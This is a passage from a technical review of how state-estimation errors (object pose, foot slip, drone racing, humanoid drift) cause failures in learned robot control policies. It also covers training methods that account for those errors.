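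In *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (2026), a large pre-trained model controls a gripper, and a second, smaller policy adds corrections based on the object's estimated pose. When the pose estimator, FoundationPose, gave an offset or drifting pose, the corrections went in the wrong direction. In another case, the system tracked a reflection on the table instead of the cube. A confidence check was supposed to catch bad estimates, but these passed it.

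Few studies count how many failures come from perception. In *FOCI Policy* (2026), pose errors caused 54 per cent of 26 failed trials of a robot arm grasping and placing objects. That system estimates each pose only once, so the share might be different for a policy that tracks poses continuously. *Play2Perfect* (2026) reports that perception was still a major cause of failure in its assembly tasks, even after the researchers made some parts three times larger, mainly so that the hand would not hide them.

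Continuous tracking works well when the object stays visible enough. In *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026), a robot hand moved each of four objects through at least five target poses in a row. When an experimenter pushed an object out of place, the policy used the updated pose estimate from the camera to bring it back.

### Feet that slip

Walking robots have a similar problem with velocity. Many walking policies take the speed of the robot's body as an input, but no onboard sensor measures it directly. A conventional filter calculates it from the motion of the legs and the IMU readings, assuming that a foot on the ground stays still. Under that assumption, if a planted foot moves backwards at 0.8 m/s relative to the body, the body must be moving forwards at 0.8 m/s.

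The leg calculation assumes that the foot stays still on the ground, so it is wrong when the foot slips. If the foot slides backwards at 0.3 m/s, the body may be moving at only 0.5 m/s while the calculation still gives 0.8. A policy commanded to walk at 0.8 m/s then receives a speed estimate that matches its target, and that estimate gives it no signal to change its steps.

Training on exact velocities makes this worse. In the simulator, a slip appears as a mismatch between leg motion and body speed, and a policy can learn to respond to it. On the real robot, the filter estimates body speed largely from leg motion, so much of the mismatch is missing from the policy's input during a slip.

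Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GAIT*, measured these errors on a Unitree Go1, a dog-sized four-legged robot, using motion capture for the true velocity. They compared a standard filter with a neural network that estimates velocity from the same leg and IMU data. They counted a slip whenever a foot the filter treated as planted was moving faster than 0.5 m/s. The table gives typical (root-mean-square) errors in m/s.

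| Surface | Filter, whole run | Filter, during slips | Network, whole run | Network, during slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber | 0.128 | 0.141 | 0.098 | 0.102 |
| Slippery plate with powder | 0.236 | 0.286 | 0.187 | 0.217 |
| Pebbles and loose planks | 0.235 | 0.275 | 0.187 | 0.209 |

The filter's and the network's errors both nearly doubled between rubber and the slippery plate, although the network was more accurate on every surface. Either method can get only a little information about the body's speed from a sliding foot.

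*Attention-Based Neural-Augmented Kalman Filter for Legged Robot State Estimation* (Lee and Kim, 2026) reports a less consistent effect on the same type of robot. With a filter that gives slipping feet less weight, the position error over 5 m of walking rose from 0.39 m on flat ground to 0.61 m on a Teflon sheet and 0.70 m on gravel. But the velocity error was no higher on Teflon than on flat ground, and it was lower on gravel. These results show that a slippery floor doesn't raise the velocity error in every setup, but they don't contradict those of Seo and colleagues, because the filter already compensates for slip and Lee and Kim measured errors over a travelled distance.

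Lee and Kim also report a correlation of 0.68 between a foot-slip score and the overall estimation error. This probably overstates the effect of slipping, because they calculate each foot's speed from the estimated motion of the body. If that estimate is wrong for any other reason, a stationary foot appears to slide.

Both studies measured the error in the estimates but did not test whether it made a robot fall. Lee and Kim had not yet used their improved estimates for control.

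Some developers have replaced the leg-based filter with a neural network. Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026) did so in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* for a robot that keeps moving after its leg motors fail. With both hind legs disabled, the robot drags its body along the ground, which violates the filter's assumptions about contact. The network, trained in simulation, estimates the body's velocity from recent sensor data and sends it directly to the walking policy.

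A learned velocity estimator can be less accurate when the robot walks differently than it did in training. Seo and colleagues trained theirs only on trotting, where diagonal pairs of legs move together. Its error rose from 0.105 m/s in a trot to 0.318 m/s when the robot paced, moving both legs on one side together. In the same pacing test, an earlier network had an error of 0.677 m/s, worse than the conventional filter's 0.425 m/s. If retraining the walking policy changes the gait, engineers may have to retrain the velocity estimator too.

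## Estimation failures in autonomous drone racing

Drone racing has produced the most detailed record of real flights by learned policies that rely on camera-based pose estimates. The drones fly through square gates at up to 100 km/h, crash fairly often and log their sensor data, so engineers can often work out afterwards whether the estimate was wrong. In Swift and MonoRace, the two best-documented systems, one neural network finds the gates in the image, a conventional Kalman filter estimates the state, and a second network flies the drone. In this section, "gate" means the physical frame, and the filter's test for discarding measurements, which earlier sections called a gate, is called the rejection test.

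### Swift and its model of perception error

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone built at the University of Zurich that raced three human champions in 2022 and won 15 of 25 races. Swift flew three laps of a 75 m indoor track with seven gates, using only onboard sensors.

1. A ready-made camera unit ran VIO and reported the drone's motion 100 times a second.
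2. A network found the corners of the gates in the images. From these corners and a map of the track, the software calculated the drone's pose.
3. A Kalman filter compared this position with the VIO position. It estimated how far the VIO had drifted and how fast the drift was growing, and the software subtracted the drift.
4. The policy received the corrected state, the position of the next gate and its own previous command. It then chose the total thrust and the rotation rates.

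At racing speed, motion blur makes the VIO lose the points it tracks, and its estimate drifts badly. To measure these errors, Kaufmann and colleagues flew the drone for about 50 seconds with a policy that received its position from motion capture, and recorded what the onboard VIO would have reported. They fitted a Gaussian process to these recordings, a statistical model that can generate new error curves resembling the measured ones. The generated errors change smoothly along the lap, as real drift does, instead of jumping at random at every step. They then continued training the policy in simulation with these errors added to its input, to prepare it for drift in real flight.

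This training made a large difference in simulation. Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with a policy trained on exact states, a policy trained with randomised physics and observations, and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed path. All four completed the track when given exact states and simple physics. With realistic perception errors, only Swift completed a lap. The others improved when the researchers gave them the same error model, but Swift was still the only one that finished reliably. Unrealistically, the simulated errors did not depend on where a controller pointed the camera, so looking away from the gates did not increase them.

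Of Swift's ten lost races, four ended in a collision with the opponent, four ended in a collision with a gate, and two were lost because the drone was slower. A drone can hit a gate because its state estimate is wrong or because its policy leaves too little clearance, and the published breakdown does not separate these causes. Swift also could not detect its opponent, so an accurate estimate of its own pose might not have prevented the four collisions with the opponent.

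### From image to motor command in MonoRace

Swift's method needs a motion-capture system at the track to measure the perception errors. The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) ruled that out for its competition in April 2025. Teams received identical drones with an IMU and a single rolling-shutter camera, which records each image line by line and so distorts it during fast motion. The main event was a two-lap time trial through 11 gates, each with an opening 1.5 m wide.

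MonoRace, from Delft University of Technology, won the time trial and then a knockout tournament against human pilots. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) calls this the first win by an AI-controlled drone over a human pilot in an international racing competition.

The Delft team did not use VIO, which performs poorly in racing. In *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing*, Azhari, Han and colleagues (2025) tested six VIO programs on two recordings of piloted racing flights. Two programs failed on both recordings and a third failed on one. Their entry, from the South Korean institute KAIST, combined a working VIO program with gate detections and a conventional controller. It came third in the time trial with a top speed of 43 km/h, compared with about 100 km/h for MonoRace.

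Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, describe the route from image to motor command.

1. **Cropping.** The camera takes 90 images a second. From the current state estimate, the software predicts where the nearest gates should appear and cuts out that part of the image, shrinking it first if the gates are too large to fit.
2. **Segmentation.** A network called GateNet marks every pixel that belongs to a gate. The team trained it mostly on synthetic pictures, with one real image for every seven synthetic ones.
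3. **Corner detection.** A conventional algorithm fits straight lines to the edges of the marked area and takes their intersections as corners. This works even when the network has rounded off a corner or missed it.
4. **Outlier rejection.** The software matches the detected corners with the predicted ones. It discards any that lie more than 100 pixels from their prediction or do not fit the same overall shift, rotation and change of size as the rest.
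5. **Pose solution.** From at least four corners and the known positions of the gates, the software calculates where the camera must be. It uses two gates together when it can, because a single distant gate hardly distinguishes a small turn from a sideways movement.
6. **Filtering.** An extended Kalman filter predicts the state from the IMU and corrects it with each pose.
7. **Control.** A policy with three layers of 64 neurons turns the state and the positions of the next two gates into commands for the four motors, 500 times a second. No conventional controller stands between the network and the motors.

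Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* describes MonoRace as flying without a preloaded map, but the fifth step requires one.

The filter adapts its noise value to each measurement. Bahnam and colleagues set the variance of a position measurement, in m², to

σ² = 0.02·d² / (N²·G)

where d is the distance to the gate in metres, N the number of corners and G the number of gates. With eight corners of one gate at 4 m, the standard deviation is 7 cm. With four corners at 10 m it is 35 cm, so the filter gives a distant, partly visible gate much less weight.

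The rejection test is unusually loose. It accepts a position computed from N corners if its distance from the estimate is less than 4N times the square root of the summed position variances. If the filter reports a standard deviation of 5 cm in each of the three directions, the test accepts a position up to 1.4 m away when it comes from four corners and up to 2.8 m away when it comes from eight. An overconfident filter can therefore accept the measurements that would correct it. However, the test stops only gross errors, so the outlier rejection in the fourth step has to catch the rest.

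That fourth step and the cropping both rely on predictions from the state estimate. If the estimate is far enough off, the software searches the wrong part of the image or discards correct corners, much as HAKUTO-R discarded correct altitudes. Even in MonoRace's fastest successful flight, only 963 of 1,620 images yielded enough corners for a pose, and the state estimate relied on the IMU between them. When the team reprocessed the images from its three fastest successful flights with a simpler rule that always cropped the centre, the filter diverged on one of the flights.

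Timing matters at this speed as well. MonoRace handles delayed images with the replay method described earlier. In a simulation with images 17 ms late, replay cut the typical position error from 29 to 10 cm. But accurate timestamps were hard to get on the competition drones. Azhari and colleagues found that the clocks of the flight controller and the main computer drifted apart. A University of Illinois team got its software running on the drone it received in Abu Dhabi, but "the sensor delay variations were too much", Mitra told the Coordinated Science Laboratory (*Illinois team looks forward to future after Abu Dhabi Autonomous Drone competition*).

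### Accelerometers pushed past their limit

MonoRace's worst estimation failures occurred when its own flying saturated the accelerometers. The policy could command a thrust of 7 g, which combined with structural vibration and sensor noise to exceed the accelerometers' 16 g limit. This happened most often in the split-S, where the drone passes through an upper gate and dives back through another directly beneath it. The saturated accelerometers gave inconsistent values, which made the fault harder to recognise than that of Schiaparelli's gyroscope, whose readings stayed at the limit when it saturated. The filter integrated these inconsistent values and diverged within moments, and several drones crashed.

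The countermeasure uses a model of the drone to calculate the expected accelerometer reading from the motor speeds and estimated velocity. If the calculated and measured accelerations differ by more than 22 m/s², the filter uses the calculated one in all three directions. It also raises its position and attitude uncertainty so that it relies more on the camera.

The threshold has to be high because the model is inaccurate. Measured forces on the fastest lap sometimes differed from the model by more than 30 per cent, and at a thrust of 7 g a 30 per cent error is 21 m/s². But a high threshold lets smaller sensor errors through. An error of 20 m/s² lasting 50 ms would go undetected and shift the velocity estimate by 1 m/s.

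The flight record of M17, the policy that won the time trial, gives some idea of how well this works. (The team named each policy after its fastest real time in seconds for the two laps.)

| Acceleration during saturation | M17 flights | Completed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer only | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Replaced by the model's value | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Saturation caused both crashes, but there were only seven flights. If the correction had no effect, both crashes would still fall among the four uncorrected flights 29 per cent of the time by chance.

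The crash logs are better evidence. Bahnam and colleagues ran both versions of the filter on data from a drone that had hit the lower gate of the split-S. The corrected version showed the drone heading for the gate, while the original placed it on a different path. To check which was right, the researchers used each estimate to project the gates onto the camera images. The projected gates lined up with the real ones only when they used the corrected estimate. This shows that the correction improves the estimate, but not that the policy would have avoided the gate in time.

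By the test in the first section, these crashes were estimation failures that began with a sensor fault. The drone policy helped to cause the fault, much as NVIDIA's robot hand blocked its own cameras' view of the cube. The simulator it trained in supplied the exact state and had no accelerometer, so nothing in training discouraged manoeuvres that would overload a real accelerometer and disrupt the state estimate.

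### Flying with corrupted images

The camera failed too. Its long cables bent under high thrust and touched other components, including a storage drive that gave off electrical noise. The interference caused purple bars, outdated rows of pixels and vertically displaced sections in the images. Over ten recorded flights, it corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the images.

Two of those flights crashed. In one, the camera stopped working in mid-air. In the other, with 75 per cent of its images corrupted, the drone flew more than 25 m without a valid image, passed through one gate and hit the next. At 17 m/s, a typical speed for the faster policies, 25 m takes about 1.5 seconds. The drone's frame is 30 cm wide, so a drone aimed at the centre of a gate has at most 60 cm to spare on each side. A velocity error of 0.4 m/s at the start of those 1.5 seconds is enough to use up that margin.

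Zhang and Jiao's simulated drone often survived several seconds without images, but it flew very slowly and had no gates to hit.

Another MonoRace drone completed both laps with half its images corrupted. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because the drone still received 45 good images a second out of 90, more than the 30 that Swift's camera delivered. The longest gap between good images probably matters more than the share corrupted. Ten flights are too few to establish what gap or share of bad images the system can tolerate, especially since one of the two crashes followed a total loss of the camera.

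Damaged images did little harm as long as good ones kept arriving, because MonoRace can discard bad data at three stages. GateNet usually finds no gate in the corrupted part of an image. If it does mark something there, the false corners rarely fit the pattern of the true ones. Finally, the filter's rejection test can discard bad data that passes the first two stages. The team later fixed the cables.

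### What the simulator left out

Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that their training simulator predicted lap times well but crashes poorly. They flew each policy 100 times in simulation, varying all the drone's physical properties by up to 30 per cent, and compared the results with real flights.

| Policy | Completed in simulation (of 100) | Completed in reality | Average real time |
|---|---|---|---|
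| M16 | 94 | 1 of 4 | 16.6 s |
| M17 | 86 | 5 of 7 | 17.3 s |
| M18 | 86 | 8 of 12 | 18.8 s |
| M19 | 100 | 5 of 7 | 19.6 s |
| M22 | 98 | 7 of 9 | 22.0 s |
| M23 | 100 | 38 of 43 | 23.7 s |

Of the 82 real flights, 18 failed, compared with about three expected at the simulated rates. Bahnam and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in vision-based state estimation, which the simulator did not model accurately and which sometimes caused real crashes. These errors cannot explain all 18 failures, because most of M23's came from hardware or development problems. The comparison is weakest for M16, which has only four flights. The team used this policy in the semi-final and final against human pilots. The official results list no finishing time for either the drone or its opponent in the final.

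The team also admits that the control network assumes a perfect state estimate, which it never gets in flight. They randomised the motors, the drag and the drone's response to torque, in some cases by more than 50 per cent, but these variations represent errors in the physics, not in the state estimate. A policy can learn to cope with a weak motor because the drone's sluggish response shows up in its input, but nothing unusual appears there when the estimate is 50 cm off. According to Live Science, Guido de Croon, one of the researchers, explained that they did not simulate vision during training because the network receives an estimated state instead of images.

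Two features of the training partly make up for this. One is a penalty whenever the next gate's centre is more than 60 degrees from the camera's line of sight. Without it, nothing in the training would teach the policy to keep gates in view. Swift's reward had a similar term.

M17 also trained with a narrower gate than the real one. In training, the drone was a single point flying through an opening 45 cm wide, so a successful path stayed within 22.5 cm of the centre. A real gate leaves about 60 cm on each side of the drone, which gives M17 nearly 40 cm of margin for errors in the position estimate. That margin covers ordinary measurement noise, but not the errors of a filter that has diverged.

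Swift's error model addressed the problem more directly, but building it required motion capture. Bahnam and colleagues suggest training a single network to map images to commands, which would let it learn how reliable its visual input is. SkyDreamer and other pixel-based racers, covered in the next section, already work this way.

### Checking the estimate against the gates

Without motion capture, the Delft team also had no true position to compare its estimates against. It used the gates instead, since their size and shape are known and the camera records them on every lap.

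For each image, the software uses the estimated pose and the map to draw the gates where the camera should have seen them, then compares the drawing with the pixels that GateNet marked. The score is the intersection over union, which is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover. If one side of a gate is 10 pixels wide and the drawing is off by 2 pixels across that width, the two share 8 pixels and together cover 12, so the score is 0.67. The team averaged the score over whole flights and kept changes to the estimator that raised it. It had first tried adding up the filter's innovations, but found the overlap score more sensitive to errors that build up over time.

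The main use was to find the angle of the camera, which sat on a flexible plastic mount and could shift after any impact. If the software's value for this angle is 2 degrees off, a gate 10 m away appears 35 cm from its true position. The error recurs in every image, so the filter cannot average it away. After a crash or repair, the team flew one of its safer policies round the track. An optimisation program then tried 40 sets of camera angles on the recorded data to find the highest-scoring set.

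In one test on real data, the team deliberately set all three starting angles 2 degrees off. The score rose from 0.64 to 0.78, and the recovered angles came within 1 degree of those from a standard calibration tool. In ten simulated flights, where the true angles were known, the average errors were 0.14 degrees in pitch, 0.49 in roll and 0.71 in yaw. The yaw error would still shift the apparent position of a gate 10 m away by 12 cm.

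A high score means that the estimate, the map and the camera angles agree with the images, but each could still be wrong. Suppose one gate stands 20 cm to the left of its position on the map. A drone that locates itself by that gate alone will misjudge its position by 20 cm, and the drawn gate will still match the image. The error does no harm at that gate, since the drone needs only its position relative to the opening, but it becomes a problem when the drone turns towards the next gate. The method also works only while gates are in view and GateNet marks them correctly.

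### The 2026 season

The second Abu Dhabi championship, on 21 and 22 January 2026, was faster than the first. ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release from the organisers, gives the fastest autonomous lap as 12.032 seconds, by the local team TII Racing. The Delft team came second with 12.832 seconds. In the final between human and machine, the South Korean pilot MinChan Kim beat TII Racing's drone by five races to four.

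The deciding race ended when the drone hit a gate and could not recover, according to Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي*. Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, told the newspaper that Kim had been able to fly on after a fall, while her team's drone could not. She also said that lighting missing from the training data can disrupt an autonomous drone's camera, and that turbulence from another drone can disturb its sensors until it loses control. Kaufmann and colleagues had acknowledged the lighting limitation in Swift. But Al Shehhi was speaking generally, and without flight logs nobody outside the team can tell whether a bad estimate caused the decisive crash.

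The same goes for a race between four autonomous drones at the event, in which two hit gates almost at once, another spiralled off course and only one finished. Flying close together increases turbulence, the chance of a blocked view of the gates and the risk of collision, but only some of these affect a drone through its state estimate.

In the AI Grand Prix, a newer contest run by the American defence company Anduril, teams also do not know beforehand exactly where the gates will be. A drone that detects a gate can therefore work out its position relative to that gate, but cannot correct its drift relative to the track as a whole. About 3,000 teams entered and 15 reached the semi-final in California, as Brejlová reports in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*. A team from Kazakhstan sent its drone off at top speed and it crashed into the first gate; Brejlová does not say why. The Czech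 team Remānguys instead had its drone look for one gate at a time, fly through it cautiously and only then search for the next. The team finished ninth and qualified for the final in Ohio.

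## Training for bad estimates, and flying without an estimator

Bahnam and colleagues trained their MonoRace policy on exact states, but it had to fly on estimated ones. Many learned controllers have this mismatch. Engineers can reduce it by adding realistic errors to the training, training the estimator together with the policy, or removing the explicit estimate. The evidence for all three remedies comes from simulations and small numbers of trials with learned policies, not from accident investigations.

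### Errors that average out and errors that stay

Suppose a humanoid robot should stay on a mark, and its odometry measures its offset from the mark 50 times a second. The true offset has a standard deviation of 5 cm, and the error in each reading has a standard deviation of 8.7 cm. The best guess of the true offset is the measured offset multiplied by

w = σ² / (σ² + ε²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the true offset and ε that of the error left after any averaging.

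If the simulator draws a new error at every step, successive errors tend to cancel. Averaging 25 readings takes half a second and cuts ε to 1.7 cm, so w is 0.89. Training then favours a policy that smooths its readings and corrects nearly the whole offset. (A policy without memory can't average readings, but the robot's inertia has a similar effect, because small corrections in opposite directions cancel.)

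If the simulator instead draws one error and keeps it for the whole training episode, averaging doesn't help, so ε stays at 8.7 cm and w falls to 0.25. Training then favours a policy that corrects only a quarter of the measured offset and relies more on other inputs, such as joint angles. This policy also corrects real offsets more weakly, so making the training errors too large causes it to underuse good position measurements.

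A policy trained only on independent noise can perform worse with a biased estimate than with no estimate. *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* tested policies that had trained with random noise on the object's pose. With random noise of 3 cm, well beyond the training range, performance stayed above 60 per cent in both tasks. But a large enough constant offset reduced performance in the syringe task below that of a policy that received no object pose.

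*MAVP* (2026) found that adding pose noise during training helped a mobile robot with an arm at every noise level tested, up to 4 cm and 2 degrees. But the tests used new noise each time the policy ran, so they do not show how the robot would cope with a persistent localisation error.

### A humanoid that chased its own position

In *From Festival Video to the Stage*, Shehata (2026) trained a 35 kg Unitree G1 humanoid to perform Awa Odori, a Japanese festival dance. The policy learned one 43-second routine by reinforcement learning in simulation. It was rewarded partly for keeping the robot close to its choreographed position, and on the real robot it received an onboard estimate of the robot's actual position.

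The policy trained with ordinary noise relied on the estimate. When the estimate drifted, the robot moved sideways with it, which led to falls in a dance with long passages on one leg. For version 3, Shehata added position, orientation and velocity errors that stayed constant through each 10-second training episode. The position error could reach 15 cm.

Shehata describes this as a model of drift, although the errors never grew during an episode. That makes less difference for this network because it has no memory, and a slow drift looks like a constant offset at any one moment. But over a long dance, real drift can grow beyond the 15 cm covered in training.

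| Version | Constant errors in training | Simulated reward | Simulated position error | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 40.3 | 0.13 m | Completed the dance twice, on a foam mat with a person steadying it |
| 3 | Yes | 35.4 | 0.53 m | Danced unsupported for 22 s on a hard floor |
| 5 | No | 44.1 | 0.11 m | Completed the dance three times in a row on a hard floor |
| 10 | No | 44.6 | 0.10 m | Danced for 9.7 minutes, ending about 1.5 m out of place |

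Version 3 earned a lower reward because it strayed further from the prescribed position. Its typical error of 53 cm was much larger than the 15 cm that the simulator added, which suggests that the policy had largely stopped correcting its position. On the real robot, it followed the drifting estimate visibly less than version 2 had. A developer choosing between the two by simulated reward would have picked version 2, which could not stand without help.

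The comparison is weak evidence for the training method, though. Shehata calls it a controlled test but acknowledges that the floor, the operator and the session were not matched between versions. Foam reliably made other versions fall, so nobody knows how version 2 would have performed on a hard floor. The result for version 3 comes from very few trials, possibly only one, and that version had also trained for 10,000 more iterations.

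The software that exported the policies sometimes corrupted settings in the controller file, which made the robot tremble, veer and fall. Shehata used checked and repaired files from version 3 onwards, so faulty settings may also have contributed to version 2's poor result.

The later versions do not settle the question. They started from version 3's network, but Shehata had switched off the constant errors to export the policy and did not switch them back on. In simulation, these versions went back to following the position estimate closely. They also performed an easier dance, with smaller leg movements and no travel across the floor. Any tolerance of drift they inherited from version 3 cannot be separated from the effects of these changes.

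Version 10 ended its 9.7-minute performance about 1.5 m behind its starting point, an average drift of 15 cm a minute. According to Shehata, the policy followed slow drift in the odometry, and the robot ended up a few centimetres further back each time it lost and regained its balance. The policy had drifted less three months earlier, and a change in the robot's calibration since then may explain the difference.

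Shehata proposes restoring the constant errors for the long dance. That might stop the robot from following false movements, but a policy that discounts its position would also correct real ones less. To return to its mark, the robot would need a reference that does not drift, such as a camera with a view of the stage.

At the speed Shehata reports, the extra training for version 3 took only about three hours on one consumer graphics card, and it needed no recordings of real errors. Swift's error model was fitted to measured drift, which made it more realistic but required motion capture.

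### Training the estimator with the policy

Engineers can train the policy with the actual estimator instead of imitating its errors. *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator* (Ji, Mun and colleagues, 2022) does this for the Mini Cheetah, a small four-legged robot. One network estimates the robot's velocity, the height of each foot and the probability that each foot is touching the ground. A second network, the policy, receives these estimates along with the sensor data. Training repeats three steps.

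1. Simulated robots walk under the current policy, which receives the current estimator's output instead of the true state.
2. The estimator's weights are adjusted to bring its output closer to the simulator's true values.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy towards commands that earned more reward, given the estimates it received.

Training therefore exposes the policy to the estimator's errors from the start, including those that occur when the feet slip. If a movement makes the estimates unreliable and the robot stumbles, training steers the policy away from that movement.

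This method also removes the need to give the estimator data on which feet are on the ground. The Mini Cheetah's built-in filter gets that data from a fixed gait schedule, whereas a learned policy develops its own gait and changes it with speed. The robot still uses one conventional estimator, a Kalman filter inside the IMU that supplies its orientation.

Ji and colleagues ran the real robot on normal ground and on a plate covered with slippery powder. The plate's friction coefficient was 0.22, about half the lowest value in training. The table gives the highest average speed in metres per second.

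| Policy | Velocity input in training | Velocity input on the robot | Normal ground | Slippery plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Kalman filter | Exact | Kalman filter | 2.18 | 2.19 |
| Without estimator | None | None | 3.20 | 3.14 |
| Concurrent | Network | Network | 3.33 | 3.25 |
| Concurrent, also trained on slopes | Network | Network | 3.75 | 3.54 |

Removing the Kalman filter added about 1 m/s on both surfaces, and the learned estimator added only about 0.1 m/s more. The filter may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers had to replace its gait schedule with a simple rule for detecting contact.

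During short walking tests, Ji and colleagues ran a Kalman filter alongside the two concurrent policies and compared both estimates with the true velocity. The learned estimator had the larger error in six of the eight comparisons. On the slippery plate, for example, one policy's estimator was wrong by 0.12 m/s in the forward direction and the filter by 0.05 m/s. The concurrent policies still followed their commands better than the policy that used the filter. The concurrent policies had trained with imperfect estimates, while the filter-based policy had trained on exact velocities. Ji and colleagues also suggest that other inputs, such as recent joint movements, helped the concurrent policies compensate.

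To isolate the effect of training the policy and estimator together, Ji and colleagues ran a comparison in simulation. They trained another policy on exact states and then trained an estimator to go with it. This estimator's error in forward velocity was 0.060 m/s, against 0.024 m/s for the one trained concurrently, and its policy followed speed commands less closely. They think the concurrent policy had learned to avoid movements that its estimator handled badly. Another possible reason is that the second estimator had learned from a policy that received exact states, and the robot moved differently once the policy had to use estimates.

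That dependence on familiar movements is the method's main drawback. The concurrent estimator's error in forward velocity was about 0.1 m/s on the real robot, four to five times its error in simulation, although the tests differed. It also detected footfalls about 0.04 s late, partly because the real robot's drive chains and rubber feet give slightly. Seo and colleagues found that a learned estimator's error could triple when a robot switched from trotting to pacing.

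*TRACE* (2026) explains that an estimator trained on data from a single walking policy may fit that policy's step timing and foot contacts too closely. Even the same policy produces somewhat different movements on a real robot, so the estimator gets unfamiliar data. The paper proposes varying the policy's commands while collecting training data, by making the movements larger or smaller, shifting them or smoothing them, so that the estimator trains on a wider range of step lengths and impacts.

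Turrisi and colleagues' fault-tolerant robot is a recent example of concurrent training. An additional network, trained at the same time, identifies which legs have failed and selects a walking policy specialised for that fault. This adds another possible error, because a false diagnosis would select a policy meant for a different fault. The researchers walked a real robot over rocks with one leg disabled and dragged it across flat ground with two disabled, but they compared policies by walking reward, not by the accuracy of the velocity estimate.

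Concurrent training does not take long. Ji and colleagues needed four hours, and their estimator runs in 7 microseconds, compared with 34 for the Kalman filter.

### Racing from pixels

*Demonstrating Agile Flight from Pixels without State Estimation* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2024) describes a racing drone that flies without an explicit state estimate. A detection network marks the inner edges of the gates in each camera image, and a policy turns a small version of the resulting image into commands for thrust and rotation rates. The policy has no map or IMU data, and its only memory is its last three commands.

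The drone completed all six real runs on a figure-8 track, at up to 40 km/h and 2 g. Its laps took as long as those of a policy that received its state from motion capture, but it passed the gates an average of 49 cm from their centres, compared with 37 cm for that policy. The drone sent its video to a ground station because it did not carry the necessary computers.

Geles and colleagues still used the true state during training. They gave the simulator's exact state to the critic, a second network trained to predict future reward, which helps evaluate the policy's commands. When they gave the critic only the images, the policy failed on every track. Training took about a day, compared with three hours for a policy that received the state directly.

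The policy's main weakness was its lack of memory. If no gate was visible for several images in a row, the success rate dropped drastically. A filter would have continued its estimate from IMU data, but this policy had almost no information to act on.

### SkyDreamer's readable memory

*SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) adds a memory and a way to read it. The system flew on the same type of drone as MonoRace, running 90 times a second with all computation on board.

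1. A network marks the pixels that belong to gates.
2. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, combines this picture with gyroscope readings, motor speeds and the map positions of the next three gates.
3. A policy turns the contents of the memory directly into four motor commands.
4. A decoder translates the memory into position, velocity and attitude, as well as the camera's angles and the motors' strength.

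In training, the simulator supplies the true values of all these quantities, and the recurrent network learns to store the information the decoder needs to recover them. In simulated flights, the decoded position was typically off by 10 to 15 cm, and the decoded velocity by about 0.5 m/s in each direction. SkyDreamer does not use an accelerometer, so it avoids the saturation that crashed several MonoRace drones.

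On small tracks, it completed 75 of 75 laps in 15 flights, at up to 13 m/s and 6 g. That count excludes one flight that was aborted because of a wrong estimate. The software moves on to the next gate when the decoded position indicates that the drone has passed the current one. In the aborted flight, a small error kept the decoded position from crossing the gate's plane, so the software never moved on. Verraest and colleagues then changed the rule to trigger 15 cm before the plane. The failure resembles a missed touchdown, in that a small numerical error caused a yes-or-no check to give the wrong result.

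The researchers also had to cover part of the room that the first network kept mistaking for a gate. On a larger track, SkyDreamer completed five of six flights at up to 21 m/s, touching gates lightly in three of them. The sixth flight, which used a drone whose camera angles were outside the range used in training, ended in a crash. Verraest and colleagues consider this mismatch the likely cause.

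But SkyDreamer coped with one condition outside its training range, a drop of about 30 per cent in the motors' top speed as a battery ran down. The decoded value for top speed followed the decline, and the drone changed its path and finished its laps.

Training took about 50 hours on a partition of a data-centre graphics processor. But the decoder makes errors easier to find, because engineers can, without another flight, replay recorded images and sensor readings through a revised network and see whether its state estimates improve.

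### Getting up after a fall

In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to right a drone lying upside down by reversing its propellers, then hover above the place where it had been lying. The drone has an IMU, a distance sensor and an optical-flow sensor, which measures how fast the ground below appears to move. The distance and optical-flow sensors give no valid readings when the drone is inverted, so it has few usable measurements.

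An optical-flow reading mixes rotation with movement over the ground. Apart from noise, it equals

f = Ω + v/d

where Ω is the rotation rate, v the speed over the ground and d the distance to it. If the reading is 1.5 rad/s while the drone rotates at 1.0 rad/s at a height of 0.8 m, the speed is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 m/s. A policy can work this out from one set of valid readings. To get back above its starting point, however, it also has to keep track of how far it has moved, including while the sensors are useless.

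The policy therefore has a recurrent memory of 64 numbers. It also receives a flag showing whether each of the two ground sensors is valid, so it can tell a missing reading from a real zero. In simulation, it recovered in 95.0 per cent of 5,000 attempts, compared with 86.6 per cent for a version without memory. When the critic received sensor data instead of the true state, the success rate was 7 per cent.

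The real drone recovered in all ten trials without disturbances, in eight of ten in wind, and in eight of ten with added weight. Half of the trials in each set started upside down. These figures count any recovery without a crash, but in simulation the drone also had to finish close to its target. In the undisturbed trials, the real drone strayed up to 53 cm sideways on average, compared with 35 cm in simulation. Zhao and colleagues mainly blame the optical-flow sensor, which works poorly over plain or badly lit ground.

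Training took only about 30 minutes on a desktop computer because the simulator did not have to render camera images. The policy still uses some estimation, since one of its inputs is the direction of gravity relative to the drone, which flight software normally computes with an attitude filter. In this field, "without explicit state estimation" often means only that no separate software estimates position and velocity.

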